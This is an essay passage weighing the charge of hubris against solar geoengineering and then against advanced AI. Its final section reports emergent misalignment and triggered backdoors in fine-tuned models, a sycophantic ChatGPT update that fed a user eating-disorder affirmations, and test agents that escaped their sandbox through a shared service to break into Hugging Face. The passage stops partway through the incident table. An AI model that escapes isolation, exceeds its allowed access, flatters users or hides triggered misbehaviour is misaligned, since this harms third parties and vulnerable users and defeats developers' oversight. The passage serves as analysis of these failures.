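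An algorithm also works toward whatever target people give it. *Kicking the Can Down the Road*, a 2024 study of delayed deployment, used the same four latitudes and three temperature measures. One set of its simulations was meant to aim for 1.5 °C of warming but was mistakenly run with a slightly lower target. The researchers could correct for this afterwards by comparing that set with their other simulations. A real operator could not make such a comparison because there is only one Earth, although anyone could read the target and object to it.

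### When the particles cool less than expected

A simplified example shows what yearly adjustment can and cannot correct. Suppose an operator wants 1 °C of cooling and expects 0.1 °C from each million tonnes injected per year, so she injects 10 million tonnes a year. But the particles cool 30 percent less than she expected. Each year she measures the shortfall and increases the yearly injection by the amount that would remove it if her original estimate were right. The example assumes for now that the temperature responds immediately.

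Suppose also that each million tonnes reduces summer rain in some region by 0.5 percent, and that nobody has included this effect in the algorithm.

| Year | Injection (million tonnes) | Cooling (°C) | Shortfall (°C) | Regional rainfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | −5.0% |
| 2 | 13.0 | 0.91 | 0.09 | −6.5% |
| 3 | 13.9 | 0.97 | 0.03 | −7.0% |
| 4 | 14.2 | 0.99 | 0.01 | −7.1% |

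She never learns why the particles were weak, but she can correct the temperature without knowing. Her estimate stays wrong by the same amount every year, yet the temperature error almost disappears because she injects more. The extra injection also increases the loss of rain by two-fifths.

The operator could add rainfall to the algorithm, but she cannot hold both temperature and rainfall at their targets by adjusting only one quantity. When researchers used injections to hold global rainfall steady in one model, some warming remained. Injecting at more latitudes, or in particular seasons, would give her more quantities to adjust. Kravitz and colleagues suggest both, but expect that no combination of injections may be able to meet some objectives. *Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications* (2024), a paper on applying control engineering to the climate, separates choosing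 the best target from reaching it. Engineers have made far more progress on reaching a target than anyone has made on agreeing which regions' rainfall to protect.

The real ocean also responds slowly, which causes the same problem that players had in the beer game. Suppose the temperature closes only 18 percent of the remaining gap to its final value each year, a delay of about five years. If the operator starts again with 10 million tonnes and applies her rule as before, by the fifth year she will be injecting about 31 million tonnes, more than twice what she needs. This happens because she keeps correcting an error that her earlier injections were already going to remove. By the eighth year, the cooling will be 43 percent greater than she intended.

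Kravitz and colleagues avoided this by making small corrections. In their model, removing 1 °C of excess warming takes an optical depth of about 0.19, but the algorithm's immediate response was only 0.028, about a seventh of that. As a result, the system took about 15 years to settle.

### Telling a bad year from a side effect

An operator has to detect a change in rainfall before correcting it. Regional rainfall varies a lot from year to year even without intervention. Suppose it typically varies by 15 percent, and the injections reduce it by 7.1 percent, as in the example. Averaging over n years reduces the random variation to 15/√n percent. For the loss to be twice that variation, the operator needs (2 × 15/7.1)² years of data, or about 18. This assumes that the operator already knows the old average exactly and that climate change isn't also altering rainfall.

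During those years, people would surely blame the programme for droughts it did not cause, and its operators could deny responsibility for those it did cause. Global temperature is much less noisy, so yearly adjustments based on it make sense.

In *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies*, Petchetti and Visioni (2026) tested how quickly one could tell from the climate which injection plan was being used. They took simulations of five plans that all aimed for the same global temperature. One plan injected only at the equator, for example, and another at 60 degrees north and south. They trained a statistical classifier on some of the simulations, then used it to identify the plans in the others from temperature, rainfall and sea ice.

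The classifier could reliably tell the plans apart 8 to 14 years after injections began. At its best, it was right 87 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. No single measurement from a single region gave more than 60 percent accuracy, so the differences were small and scattered. Global temperature alone was useless for telling the plans apart, as expected, since they all had the same target.

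Cruder interventions can be detected sooner. Petchetti and Visioni cite one study in which a classifier could identify within about two years which of seven latitudes an uncoordinated injection came from. In another, detecting one carefully managed programme from its effects on the climate took up to a decade. Satellites could detect the particles much earlier, but that would not show how the particles had affected the monsoon. These estimates may be optimistic, because the classifiers were trained and tested on the same climate model.

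### Termination shock

Aerosols offset the warming from greenhouse gases without removing the gases. If injections stopped suddenly after several decades, the offset warming would occur much faster than it would have without the injections. Researchers call this termination shock.

The simulations by Lee and colleagues can be used to estimate how much the planet would warm if injections stopped. By the 2070s, the simulated particles were offsetting about 1.4 °C of warming, while greenhouse gases were adding 0.3 °C per decade. If the particles last one year on average and the surface temperature responds with a delay of five years, only 0.03 °C of the offset warming returns in the first six months after injections stop. About 0.8 °C returns within five years and 1.2 °C within ten. With the 0.3 °C added by greenhouse gases, the planet warms by 1.5 °C in a decade, five times the rate from greenhouse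 gases alone. The same calculation for the much larger programme simulated in 2017 gives about 4.5 °C.

IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) describes termination as potentially catastrophic for farming and biodiversity, because neither would have time to adapt. Few researchers dispute that a large and lasting interruption would be very harmful, but researchers disagree about how likely one is.

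Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that people had assumed an interruption would be dangerous without examining the risk. An interruption would cause little warming at first, so there would be months to restart. Countries would have a strong reason to do so, and a few could keep spare aircraft. Parker and Irvine concluded that a system with backup equipment and the support of several powerful countries would survive all but the most extreme disasters.

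The exception is important because a war or pandemic severe enough to stop the injections would probably also prevent anyone from restarting them, as Seth Baum and two colleagues pointed out in 2013. Survivors would then face rapid warming on top of the original disaster. Backup aircraft make ordinary failures much less dangerous but do little about this one. Parker and Irvine's argument also relies on governments continuing to cooperate for as long as the particles are offsetting a lot of warming, which could be a century or more, and nobody has a good record of predicting cooperation over that long a period.

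A slow exit would avoid the shock. If operators withdrew 1.4 °C of cooling evenly over 50 years, they would add about 0.28 °C of warming per decade, roughly doubling the usual rate. But if they discovered in the fortieth year that the injections were damaging a monsoon, they would have to choose between continuing the damage for decades and letting the planet warm very fast. The particles would clear within a couple of years, but a society that had come to depend on them could not adjust that quickly. Collingridge feared this kind of entrenchment.

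### Trials that stopped

Almost all outdoor experiments have been far too small to affect the climate. A group at Harvard planned one called SCoPEx, in which a balloon would release up to 2 kg of mineral dust in the stratosphere and fly back through the plume to measure it. The first flight, planned for 2021 over northern Sweden, would only have tested the equipment. The Saami Council, which represents indigenous people in the region, objected along with environmental groups, and the Swedish Space Corporation canceled the flight. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without having released anything.

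In April 2024, researchers from the University of Washington began spraying sea-salt particles from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California. They were studying how to brighten low clouds over the ocean, a different way to reflect sunlight. City officials halted the tests within weeks. The city's consultants found no measurable health risk, but in June the council voted unanimously not to let the work resume.

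In 2022 Make Sunsets, a California start-up, began releasing balloons filled with sulphur dioxide over Mexico and the United States. It funded the releases by selling "cooling credits". Mexico responded by announcing a ban. LatestLY reports that the company claims to have released 213 balloons. SilverLining, a non-profit group that works on near-term climate risks, says the amounts of sulphur dioxide are too small to have any measurable benefit.

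These cases are unusual evidence about overconfidence, because the researchers who consulted most widely were the ones whose experiments never flew. The Harvard group probably did not overestimate its control over 2 kg of dust. Opponents mainly feared what the experiment would lead to. Church (2026), writing for a campaign against geoengineering, argues in *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire* that nobody can test the effects of solar geoengineering without a long, large-scale deployment, which would turn the Earth into a laboratory.

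She is right about the effects on climate. POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing for the UK Parliament, describes small outdoor experiments as releasing between 1 kg and 1 tonne, and intermediate ones as releasing up to 1,000 tonnes. Even 1,000 tonnes is less than a ten-thousandth of the yearly injections in the four-model comparison, far too little to show what would happen to rainfall. But small releases can show how droplets form and grow behind an aircraft, one of the processes that models represent worst and that researchers could not settle by studying Pinatubo. A programme could therefore pass every such test while its use for managing the climate remained largely untested.

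### Public research and private ventures in 2026

The UK government opposes deployment but pays for research. Its funding agency ARIA is supporting five small outdoor experiments, and another public body funds modelling. POST puts worldwide funding for research on solar geoengineering from 2007 to 2025 at about $340 million, half of it public. Companies and philanthropists provided more than $60 million in 2025.

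Governments elsewhere are more restrictive. In April 2026 the Council of the European Union called for a moratorium on deployment. Church reports that the following month the United Nations Environment Programme concluded in a paper that the science does not support solar geoengineering as a viable climate solution. The agency also called for more research, which Church thinks will make the technology seem normal. In the United States, Tennessee passed a ban in 2024 on releases intended to alter the weather, temperature or sunlight, and Florida and Louisiana passed their own in 2025. Even in states with bans, stratospheric winds would bring in particles released elsewhere.

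Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American start-up that has raised $60 million to develop reflective particles, has attracted the most concern of any company. It planned to begin outdoor experiments as early as April 2026. Douglas MacMartin, who helped design the feedback simulations, told reporters that it was moving far too quickly. Critics also object that the company has been secretive about its materials and would profit from deployment. Because outsiders do not know what the particles are made of, they cannot check the company's forecasts about them.

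Sulphate may be hard to replace. Researchers at Columbia University reported in 2025 that several proposed mineral alternatives tend to clump together when released, which makes them reflect less light, and that some would be difficult to obtain in sufficient quantities. Models that assume the particles stay separate may therefore overstate how well these minerals would work.

Practical limits may reduce the risk of rogue players controlling the Earth's temperature. Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a Harvard-published finding that they are unlikely to do so. That leaves powerful states and well-funded companies, and Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, argues that both increasingly see the technology as a source of strategic advantage. Someone must set the target for an algorithm that adjusts injections every year, and rivals might each set their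 own. In November 2026, researchers, advocates and funders met in Iceland to discuss deliberate intervention in the climate. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that the meeting was closed to the public.

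## Is cooling the planet hubristic? The dispute among philosophers

For many years most climate scientists disapproved of discussing solar geoengineering in public. That began to change in 2006, when Paul Crutzen, a Nobel Prize-winning atmospheric chemist, called for research into it. Crutzen still thought cutting emissions was by far the better course, but judged attempts to do so "grossly unsuccessful". In the same issue of the journal, the climate scientist Jeffrey Kiehl (2006), in *Geoengineering Climate Change*, called it "the ultimate state of hubris to believe we can control Earth". Philosophers took up the charge of hubris and still disagree about what it means and to whom it applies.

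### Knowledge, power and goodness

Meyer and Uhle quote the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who wrote in 2010 that at least one core wrong of geoengineering is best described in terms of character traits such as hubris. Gardiner also describes a "moral corruption" in which people twist moral discussion to serve their own ends. In *Ethical Anxieties About Geoengineering* (2011), Clive Hamilton applies this idea to governments that could cut emissions but prefer a riskier substitute. He suggests that promoting the substitute gives them a kind of absolution.

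Hamilton, an Australian professor of public ethics, finds two ideas in the phrase "playing God" and thinks both can trouble atheists. One is that people enter a domain that is not properly theirs. Most cultures have treated the sky as the home of the gods, and regulating sunlight would mean intervening there. The other is that people claim godlike qualities they lack, and only this idea is a form of the hubris objection. Hamilton follows the philosopher Tony Coady in listing these qualities as complete knowledge, unlimited power and perfect goodness.

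Hamilton argues that climate science has undermined the claim to knowledge by showing how poorly researchers can predict when the climate will cross a threshold. On power, he reports that fossil fuels burned between 1950 and 2050 will probably cancel the next ice age, due in about 50,000 years. Nobody intended this, so people can have enormous power over the climate without being able to direct it. As for goodness, people are discussing geoengineering because rich countries failed to act justly on emissions, and he sees no reason to expect a juster cooling programme from them. He does not treat these objections as grounds for a categorical ban.

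The point about goodness extends Meyer and Uhle's definition of hubris beyond technical and epistemic abilities. An operator could control the temperature perfectly and still overestimate how fairly she will treat the countries whose rainfall she alters.

The charge of hubris fits some advocates much better than others. Hamilton distinguishes three reasons for cooling the planet, which are to buy time while clean energy gets cheaper, to have a tool ready for an emergency, and to save money. Crutzen wanted a tool against drastic warming, and someone with that aim may be quite pessimistic about the results. Cooling the planet to save money takes far more confidence. In their 2009 book *Superfreakonomics*, Steven Levitt and Stephen Dubner called reversing global warming "a straightforward engineering problem" of getting 34 gallons of sulphur dioxide a minute into the stratosphere, or roughly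 100,000 tonnes a year. The four climate models compared in 2026 give about 0.11 °C of cooling for each million tonnes, so this amount would cool the planet by about 0.01 °C.

### The gambler who wants another loan

Meyer and Uhle argue in detail that the charge of hubris fits sunlight reflection in particular, citing the limits of climate prediction and past plans to control the climate. N. Rusin and L. Flit, writing in the Soviet Union in the mid-20th century, called the Arctic ice "a great disadvantage" and described a scheme to melt it by surrounding the Earth with a ring of white particles that would send down more sunlight. Another plan would have drained part of the Mediterranean into Central Africa. According to Meyer and Uhle, its planners did not mention the sea's importance for the Gulf Stream, which keeps north-western Europe mild.

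These schemes are weaker evidence than they seem. Like the mongoose stories, they don't provide a failure rate, and nobody carried them out. They are more useful as evidence about aims. Rusin and Flit wanted to get rid of the ice that today's advocates want to save, and better forecasting would not have corrected that aim.

Meyer and Uhle compare people who would use aerosols against the effects of carbon dioxide to a gambler with large debts who asks a friend for another loan to win back his losses. When the friend mentions his record, the gambler insists that he is exceptionally gifted and has merely been unlucky. In their view, industrial societies interfered with one part of the Earth system without expecting serious trouble and came to depend on doing so. Now some members of these societies propose to interfere with another part instead of asking which habits caused the trouble. Meyer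 and Uhle quote the British scientist James Lovelock, who expected that a planet cooled by aerosols would soon need a second medicine for the acidifying oceans, and then others.

The analogy holds only in part. The gambler's repeated losses are excellent evidence about his skill, but industrial societies did not burn coal because of a climate forecast, so the warming that followed is not similar evidence about their skill at forecasting. Many of the scientists who now study aerosols also spent years calling for emission cuts, so the person asking for the loan is often not the one who ran up the debt. Finally, refusing the loan does not add to the gambler's debts, but the planet may keep warming if nobody cools it.

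The comparison to lending to a gambler works better as a warning about what happens if emissions continue. Suppose greenhouse gases add 0.3 °C of warming a decade, and each million tonnes injected per year cools the planet by 0.11 °C. To hold the temperature steady, operators must raise the yearly injection by about 2.7 million tonnes every decade. After 50 years they are injecting nearly 14 million tonnes a year, and a sudden stop would expose people to five decades of postponed warming. If emissions reach zero after 20 years, warming roughly stops, the injection levels off at about 5.5 million tonnes a year, and the comparison is much weaker.

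### Why carbon removal comes off better

Meyer and Uhle rank geoengineering methods by how far each one extends human interference, and they do not condemn them all. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, and power stations that burn plants and bury the gas, would lower the carbon dioxide level that industry has raised. Aerosols would change a second variable, incoming sunlight, while the carbon dioxide level was still changing, which would make the whole system harder to understand. They add that people have experience of altering the carbon cycle but have never directly altered incoming sunlight on a large scale.

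Meyer and Uhle make an exception of ocean fertilisation, which they reject because it would gravely disturb ocean ecosystems. Ships would add scarce nutrients to the sea so that plankton would bloom, absorb carbon and carry some of it to the sea floor when they died. Meyer and Uhle prefer planting forests to the other methods, though they note that forests compete with food crops for land. They suggest storing captured carbon in many small sites, since a leak from one would do limited damage and engineers could use what they learned to improve the rest. They regard this willingness to learn from failure as a sign of humility. Collingridge favoured small units for a similar reason.

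The argument from experience is doubtful. Air pollution has been blocking sunlight for decades, and according to Hamilton, Crutzen worried chiefly about the burst of warming that would follow when developing countries cleaned up their air. People also have far more experience adding carbon to the atmosphere than removing it.

A better reason to rank carbon removal as less hubristic than aerosols is what happens when each one stops. If somebody switches off a carbon-capture machine, the gas already buried stays underground unless the store leaks, so stopping doesn't bring back postponed warming. But carbon removal works too slowly to help in an emergency, so it may be unable to do the job some advocates want aerosols to do.

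### Hartman on "playing God"

The ethicist Laura Hartman asks whether "playing God" is an argument at all. The argument would be that certain tasks belong to God alone, that people who take them on therefore do wrong, and that bad consequences will probably follow. She thinks this is easy to refute because it depends on a sharp line between divine and human activity, which many believers reject. Some Christians hold that people carry out God's work, and one Islamic tradition encourages believers to imitate divine attributes such as knowledge. The secular version, which forbids manipulating nature, depends on a similar line between people and nature, but a farmer who fertilises her land manipulates it and may also respect it deeply.

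Religious believers who think it can be acceptable for people to play God still set conditions. The Christian bioethicist Allen Verhey would ask whether an action takes the side of the poor and powerless. Cooling the planet with aerosols might meet that condition, since warming hurts poor people most, but Hartman puts the burden of proof on the wealthy and powerful actors who would promote it.

The environmental writer Mark Lynas argues that people already have the power to ruin the planet unwittingly, so they must learn to use it deliberately, and that false humility is now a more urgent danger than hubris. He is right that modesty can be an excuse for doing nothing, but an emergency does not make people more competent to deal with it. A passenger who has to land a plane because the pilot has collapsed should try, while recognizing that her chances are poor.

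Hartman thinks "playing God" makes more sense as a symbol, like the story of Icarus. People who use the phrase may miss a world in which the weather was not their responsibility, or distrust the character of anyone who wants to run it. She draws on the conservationist Aldo Leopold, who wanted people to see themselves as plain members of the land community, and on the theologian H. Richard Niebuhr, who thought a responsible person first asks what is going on and then looks for a fitting response. For climate policy, she suggests that the countries that caused the problem should listen to the people who suffer from it, and that those people should host the meetings and make the decisions.

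This helps explain why people keep using the phrase despite refutations, but the idea of a fitting response cannot settle many disputes. Two people of good character may disagree about a programme that slows warming everywhere but reduces rainfall in one region. Her advice about who should decide is more useful, because anyone can check whether governments have followed it.

### How the public voices the worry

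*Deliberative Mapping of options for tackling climate change* reports that citizens in British workshops on responses to climate change raised naturalness when discussing every geoengineering option, but reacted completely differently to ways of cutting emissions. *Exploring cross-national public support for the use of enhanced weathering* reviews studies with similar results. Adam Corner and colleagues found that people often saw geoengineering as interfering with natural processes without dealing with the main cause, carbon emissions. Wolske and colleagues found that people favoured planting forests, which they thought interfered less with nature, over capturing carbon from the air or from power stations that burn plants. People commonly prefer carbon removal to reflecting sunlight.

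The public therefore ranks the methods roughly as Meyer and Uhle do, but partly by how natural they seem rather than by whether engineers overrate themselves. Some people do speak of God. An Alaska Native told the researcher Wylie Carr, who also interviewed people in Kenya and the Solomon Islands, that the climate was God's and people were messing with it.

Such interviews are unusual. *‘It’s just a Band-Aid!’* cites a count of only about 30 social science studies by 2018 and notes that most of the research took place in the Global North. *Exposure to climate change information predicts public support for solar geoengineering* reports that most people know little about aerosol injection and often express concern when they learn of it. Their views may change with familiarity, as views of IVF did.

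### Does complexity only call for more research?

*Geoengineering, Science, Consequentialism and Humility*, a blog post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre, disputes Hamilton's argument, made in a paper, that the Earth's complexity resists human mastery. The post argues that complexity shows only that scientists need to learn more before they intervene. It adds that confident claims about the limits of science can themselves be hubristic, since people once said that humans would never fly or split the atom.

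Hamilton replied in the comments that he was asking a larger question about the view of humanity behind the idea that people can settle ethics by weighing consequences. He rejected the demand that he support or oppose geoengineering on those terms. His reply does not meet the criticism, because the claim that attempts to engineer the planet will fail is a prediction and needs evidence. He also wrote that, according to scientists who model future emissions, the world would be lucky to limit warming to 4 °C. Another commenter thought he relied too much on the alarming end of the research. Estimates for 2100 under present policies have since fallen to around 3 °C, which suggests that he was too confident in the forecasts he cited.

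A better answer is that the hubris objection requires only that people are now more confident than the evidence warrants, not that anyone knows cooling will fail. The Oxford reply itself says that scientists should learn more first. Flight is also a poor comparison, because engineers could build many aircraft and learn from the ones that crashed. Research short of full-scale injections cannot settle how they would affect rainfall.

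Hamilton also doubts that research is harmless. His example is carbon capture and storage, which would trap carbon dioxide from coal-fired power stations and bury it. Soon after the 1997 Kyoto climate agreement, the governments of Australia and the United States, which had declined to ratify it, began promoting the technology. Politicians elsewhere later used its promise to justify new coal plants. In 2010 and 2011, major projects in the Netherlands, Australia and Scotland collapsed because of local opposition, cost or technical trouble. Hamilton expects geoengineering research to provide the same excuse for delay. But he concedes that the example weakens the fear that research leads inevitably to use, since even a powerful lobby was losing momentum as the difficulties became clear.

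### Can refusing be hubristic?

Someone who refuses even to consider cooling the planet also takes a risk on other people's behalf. Hamilton grants that the Maldives, a low-lying island country that cannot make the large emitters stop, would have a strong moral case for protecting its citizens with aerosols. A government whose emissions are raising the sea around those islands would have little standing to call this arrogant.

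Refusing to cool the planet can also rest on the overconfidence that the objection condemns. Suppose a minister rules out research into cooling because she is sure that emissions will fall in time, or that people can adapt to whatever warming comes. She is predicting how a complex system will behave, the evidence may not support her confidence, and people in other countries will suffer if she is wrong. Another minister might refuse because she thinks that both cooling the planet and refusing to are dangerous, and that a second intervention would be harder to correct. She may be mistaken, but the charge of hubris doesn't fit her because she isn't claiming to control anything.

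The critics direct their answer mainly at rich countries. Hamilton says choosing an inferior plan is a moral failure unless the better one is out of reach, and he compares governments that claim to be helpless to prisoners whose cell door is unlocked. Meyer and Uhle add that nobody has made clear what would count as a global emergency. These are good reasons to blame the emitters and to distrust a hasty declaration of emergency, but they don't show that the people at risk would be better off if nobody had studied how to cool the planet.

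### Bad motives and continued emissions

Some supporters of geoengineering have dubious motives. Hamilton says two American think tanks, the Heartland Institute and the American Enterprise Institute, denied that people were warming the planet yet backed a technical fix for it. A defender can reply that a bad motive does not make the act wrong, because the droplets reflect the same sunlight whoever releases them.

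That is correct about a single act, but cooling would involve decades of decisions, and people's motives are evidence about how they will make the later ones. A government that starts injections to avoid cutting emissions will probably go on avoiding it, and the dose will have to keep rising. Hamilton also objects that, whatever the results, geoengineering would reward companies that obstructed climate policy. That would be unfair, though someone who cares most about the people in danger might accept it.

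Another reply is that people are already intervening in the climate. Dreiman and Green (2025), in *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument*, point out that humankind is altering it unintentionally and without control, so nobody can preserve things as they are. Hamilton's *The Philosophy of Geoengineering* (2012) discusses a more radical version. By some estimates, people began warming the planet thousands of years ago. The argument is that if humankind has been inseparable from nature for that long, the natural climate is not inherently preferable.

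Gavin (2006), in *Geo-engineering in vogue*, a post on the climate science blog RealClimate, answers by comparing geoengineering to steadying a boat that one person keeps rocking. Somebody could try to steady it with a huge array of sensors and computers, but this untested system might make things worse. The alternative is for the person rocking the boat to sit down.

This is good advice for the person rocking the boat, but the other passengers may be unable to make him sit. A boat also steadies soon after he sits, while much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so ending emissions would halt the warming without reversing most of it. Hamilton's own answer is that going from negligently warming the planet to deliberately setting its temperature is a moral leap, much as courts judge murder more severely than manslaughter. This difference in intention may justify blaming operators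 more for a drought they cause, but it does not show that they would do more harm than the emitters.

The hubris objection concerns whether people can manage the climate deliberately, and a long history of changing it by accident is no evidence that they can. Continued emissions therefore do not defeat this objection, though they do defeat one that relies on the climate being untouched by humans.

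### Tests of control, knowledge and benevolence

Dreiman and Green, writing in the journal *Science and Engineering Ethics*, try to turn the charge of playing God into something that regulators can use. They borrow three questions from the philosopher Moti Mizrahi, who bases them on the qualities that believers traditionally ascribe to God:

- Control: could the technology get out of people's control?
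- Knowledge: could it have consequences that people do not foresee?
- Benevolence: could people misuse or abuse it?

Dreiman and Green apply the three questions to a plan by Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner for halving the rate of warming over 15 years. The plan would release 100,000 tonnes of sulphur in the first year and steadily more each year after that. Dreiman and Green answer yes to all three questions. A war or pandemic could interrupt the injections, and scientists know little about how ecosystems would respond. Because the method is cheap, one country could impose it on the rest, or several could each run their own programme and cool the planet too much. Dreiman and Green see a strong case against using aerosols until people can do better in all three respects.

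They admit that people could answer yes for nearly any technology. A bicycle can get out of control, have effects its maker did not foresee, and help a thief escape. To distinguish aerosols from bicycles, regulators would have to ask how probable and severe each failure is, and whether anyone could correct it.

To test knowledge, they could require operators to publish a forecast, with its range of error, before each increase in the injections, and to check it before the next. Smith and Wagner's gradual start seems to allow this, but operators would learn little in the early years. Burning 100,000 tonnes of sulphur makes about 200,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide, enough to cool the planet by about 0.02 °C, which is much less than the natural variation from year to year. If the release grows by the same amount each year, it reaches 3 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide in year 15, enough for about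 0.3 °C. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine think that a programme offsetting only a few tenths of a degree could stop suddenly without causing termination shock. A control test could therefore forbid cooling beyond that level until independent scientists had compared the results with the forecasts.

Dreiman and Green concentrate on benevolence because they find that existing governance proposals deal mostly with control and, to a lesser extent, knowledge. They would require every project to state how it serves the common good. This is a weak test because anyone can claim good intentions, as the Queensland Bureau could have done when it released its toads.

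They would also have operators promise to compensate victims who can prove what caused their harm. This is a more serious demand, but the proof may come too late. In the earlier rainfall example, the operator needed about 18 years of data, and few farmers could wait that long. Insurance that pays for climate disasters whatever their cause, an idea they credit to others, would avoid this problem.

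Dreiman and Green's third proposal is to spend 5 percent of research budgets on independent study of ethical, legal and social effects, the same share that the Human Genome Project set aside. Funders provided roughly $340 million for solar geoengineering research between 2007 and 2025, so 5 percent would have been $17 million. The philosopher Philip Kitcher complained that the genome project's ethics programme paid too much attention to secondary social effects and too little to steering the research, and that its place inside the project ruled out truly independent criticism. Dreiman and Green address only the second complaint, by insisting that the study be independent.

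Finally, they want public decisions about geoengineering to take 2 to 4 years instead of perhaps 5 to 10, or even 1 to 2 if the situation is dire. They fear that a slow debate would produce no decision in time. But Hamilton cites a 2007 NASA workshop report that predicted that a crisis would sweep aside "ideological objections" and called this an "obvious political advantage". People who have to decide within a year during an emergency will probably rely on whatever forecasts the project's supporters give them. Independent reviewers would need to test those forecasts before the emergency begins.

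## Advanced AI: what developers foresaw and what they could correct

Critics and supporters of cooling the planet with aerosols can argue only about forecasts because nobody has done it yet, but advanced AI already has a record. Since late 2022, companies have been releasing language models to the general public. These programs produce text and computer code on request. The companies have sometimes published what they expected and what went wrong. Much of the record comes from the companies themselves, but it is detailed enough to test the objection's premises.

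### Why developers have to test a model

Developers do not write a language model's rules the way they write an ordinary program's, which a colleague can read to work out what the program will do. They choose the text the model learns from, and a training procedure adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model is good at predicting that text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the later stages of ChatGPT's training. Staff first train the model on examples of ideal answers. They then have it answer many requests, score the answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

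Training rewards a model's answers without determining why the model gives them. If the users in training are always right, a model that agrees with users only when they are right will earn the same scores as one that agrees with whatever they say. The difference appears only when a user is wrong. Researchers can link some behaviours to patterns of activity inside a model, but they cannot yet work out from the weights everything it will do, so developers have to question the finished model and watch how it responds.

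This kind of testing can miss rare faults, much as Monsanto's laboratory searches missed resistant weeds. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 10,000. There is a 90 percent chance that 1,000 test conversations would include no dangerous answers, while ten million conversations with the public would include about 1,000 dangerous answers. Running more tests helps only with faults that somebody thought to look for.

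### A narrow lesson with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a fault that hardly anyone had thought to look for. They further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and receives code with a security hole, without any warning. They then asked the model about matters unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers recommended enslaving humans, and others gave harmful advice to people who had only said they were bored.

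This spread of misalignment from a narrow task to unrelated ones is called emergent misalignment. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues ends, or uses means, that its developers did not intend. On eight questions the team had selected, about 20 percent of the retrained model's answers were misaligned, compared with almost none of the original model's. On a broader set of questions the team had fixed in advance, the figure was about 6 percent. In *Nature* in 2026, the team reported rates of up to 50 percent in some models.

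When the team used the same insecure code but had the users request it for a computer security class, the model's other answers stayed normal, so the code was not enough by itself to cause the change. The training apparently had its broad effect because the original examples showed an assistant secretly harming the person it was supposed to help.

Before publishing, the team gave AI safety researchers a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results highly surprising. The survey was informal, but because its respondents study how AI can go wrong professionally, it is good evidence for premise 3 against any developer who claims to know what a small change in training will do. It is not evidence that anyone was to blame, since the team found the effect in an experiment that put nobody at risk.

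Prediction may improve. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded models' internal activity on the test questions before the narrow training. These recordings gave some indication of how well aligned the answers to each question would be afterwards. If the result holds up, a developer could screen a model for problems before giving it narrow training, though the researchers describe only potential signals so far. They also tried different training schedules to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well with less of the broad change, but found no clear success.

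Correcting the fault has proved much easier than predicting it. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that further training on a few hundred harmless examples made a misaligned model answer normally again. But somebody has to notice the fault first. Betley's team also made a version that gave misaligned answers only when the request contained a particular trigger. Without the trigger it looked normal, so a developer who did not know about the trigger would have had no reason to retrain it.

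### The flattering update

A more ordinary fault reached the public in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter users and agree with them. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when staff tested them separately. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores used in training. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

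The updated model did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, including those about behaviour. It also went through safety checks, which were mostly about harm by malicious users. A small group of ordinary users tried it and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and no test before launch measured it. Managers launched the model despite the testers' unease because the numbers were good.

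OpenAI released the update to all users on 24 and 25 April. The updated ChatGPT praised people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, retells one case Bloomberg reported. A user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and it supplied them.

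By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which removed much of the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty update was gone within five days of its first release.

Correction worked quickly here, but the trial with users was a poor way to detect sycophancy. People often like flattery, so a more sycophantic model could get better results in the trial.

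It would be harsh to blame the managers for trusting many users' ratings over a few testers' hunches. The stronger criticism is that the launch process included no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. OpenAI later added a test and said that behavioural faults could now block a launch. It also admitted to misjudging its users. Many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and the company had not made this a primary concern. The developers could not have learned about this change from the model alone, even if they had understood it perfectly.

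### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit security flaws in software. The models were working as agents, each using tools to carry out a task in many steps without a person directing it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main model involved was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

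OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards because it could not measure the full abilities of a model that refused dangerous requests. Instead, it isolated the agents by giving each its own virtual computer, and believed that they could not reach the internet or one another. But all the agents fetched software from one shared internal service, and they found ways to use it to reach both the internet and one another. The table follows the chronology in the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

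| 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchange notes and reach the internet | One team notices, but the news does not reach the leaders who later handle the incident |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | Responders trace it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | The shared service breaks down | Staff take it offline and close the flaws they find |
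| 7–8 July | Testing resumes, and agents are online again within about a day | Nobody notices |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody notices |
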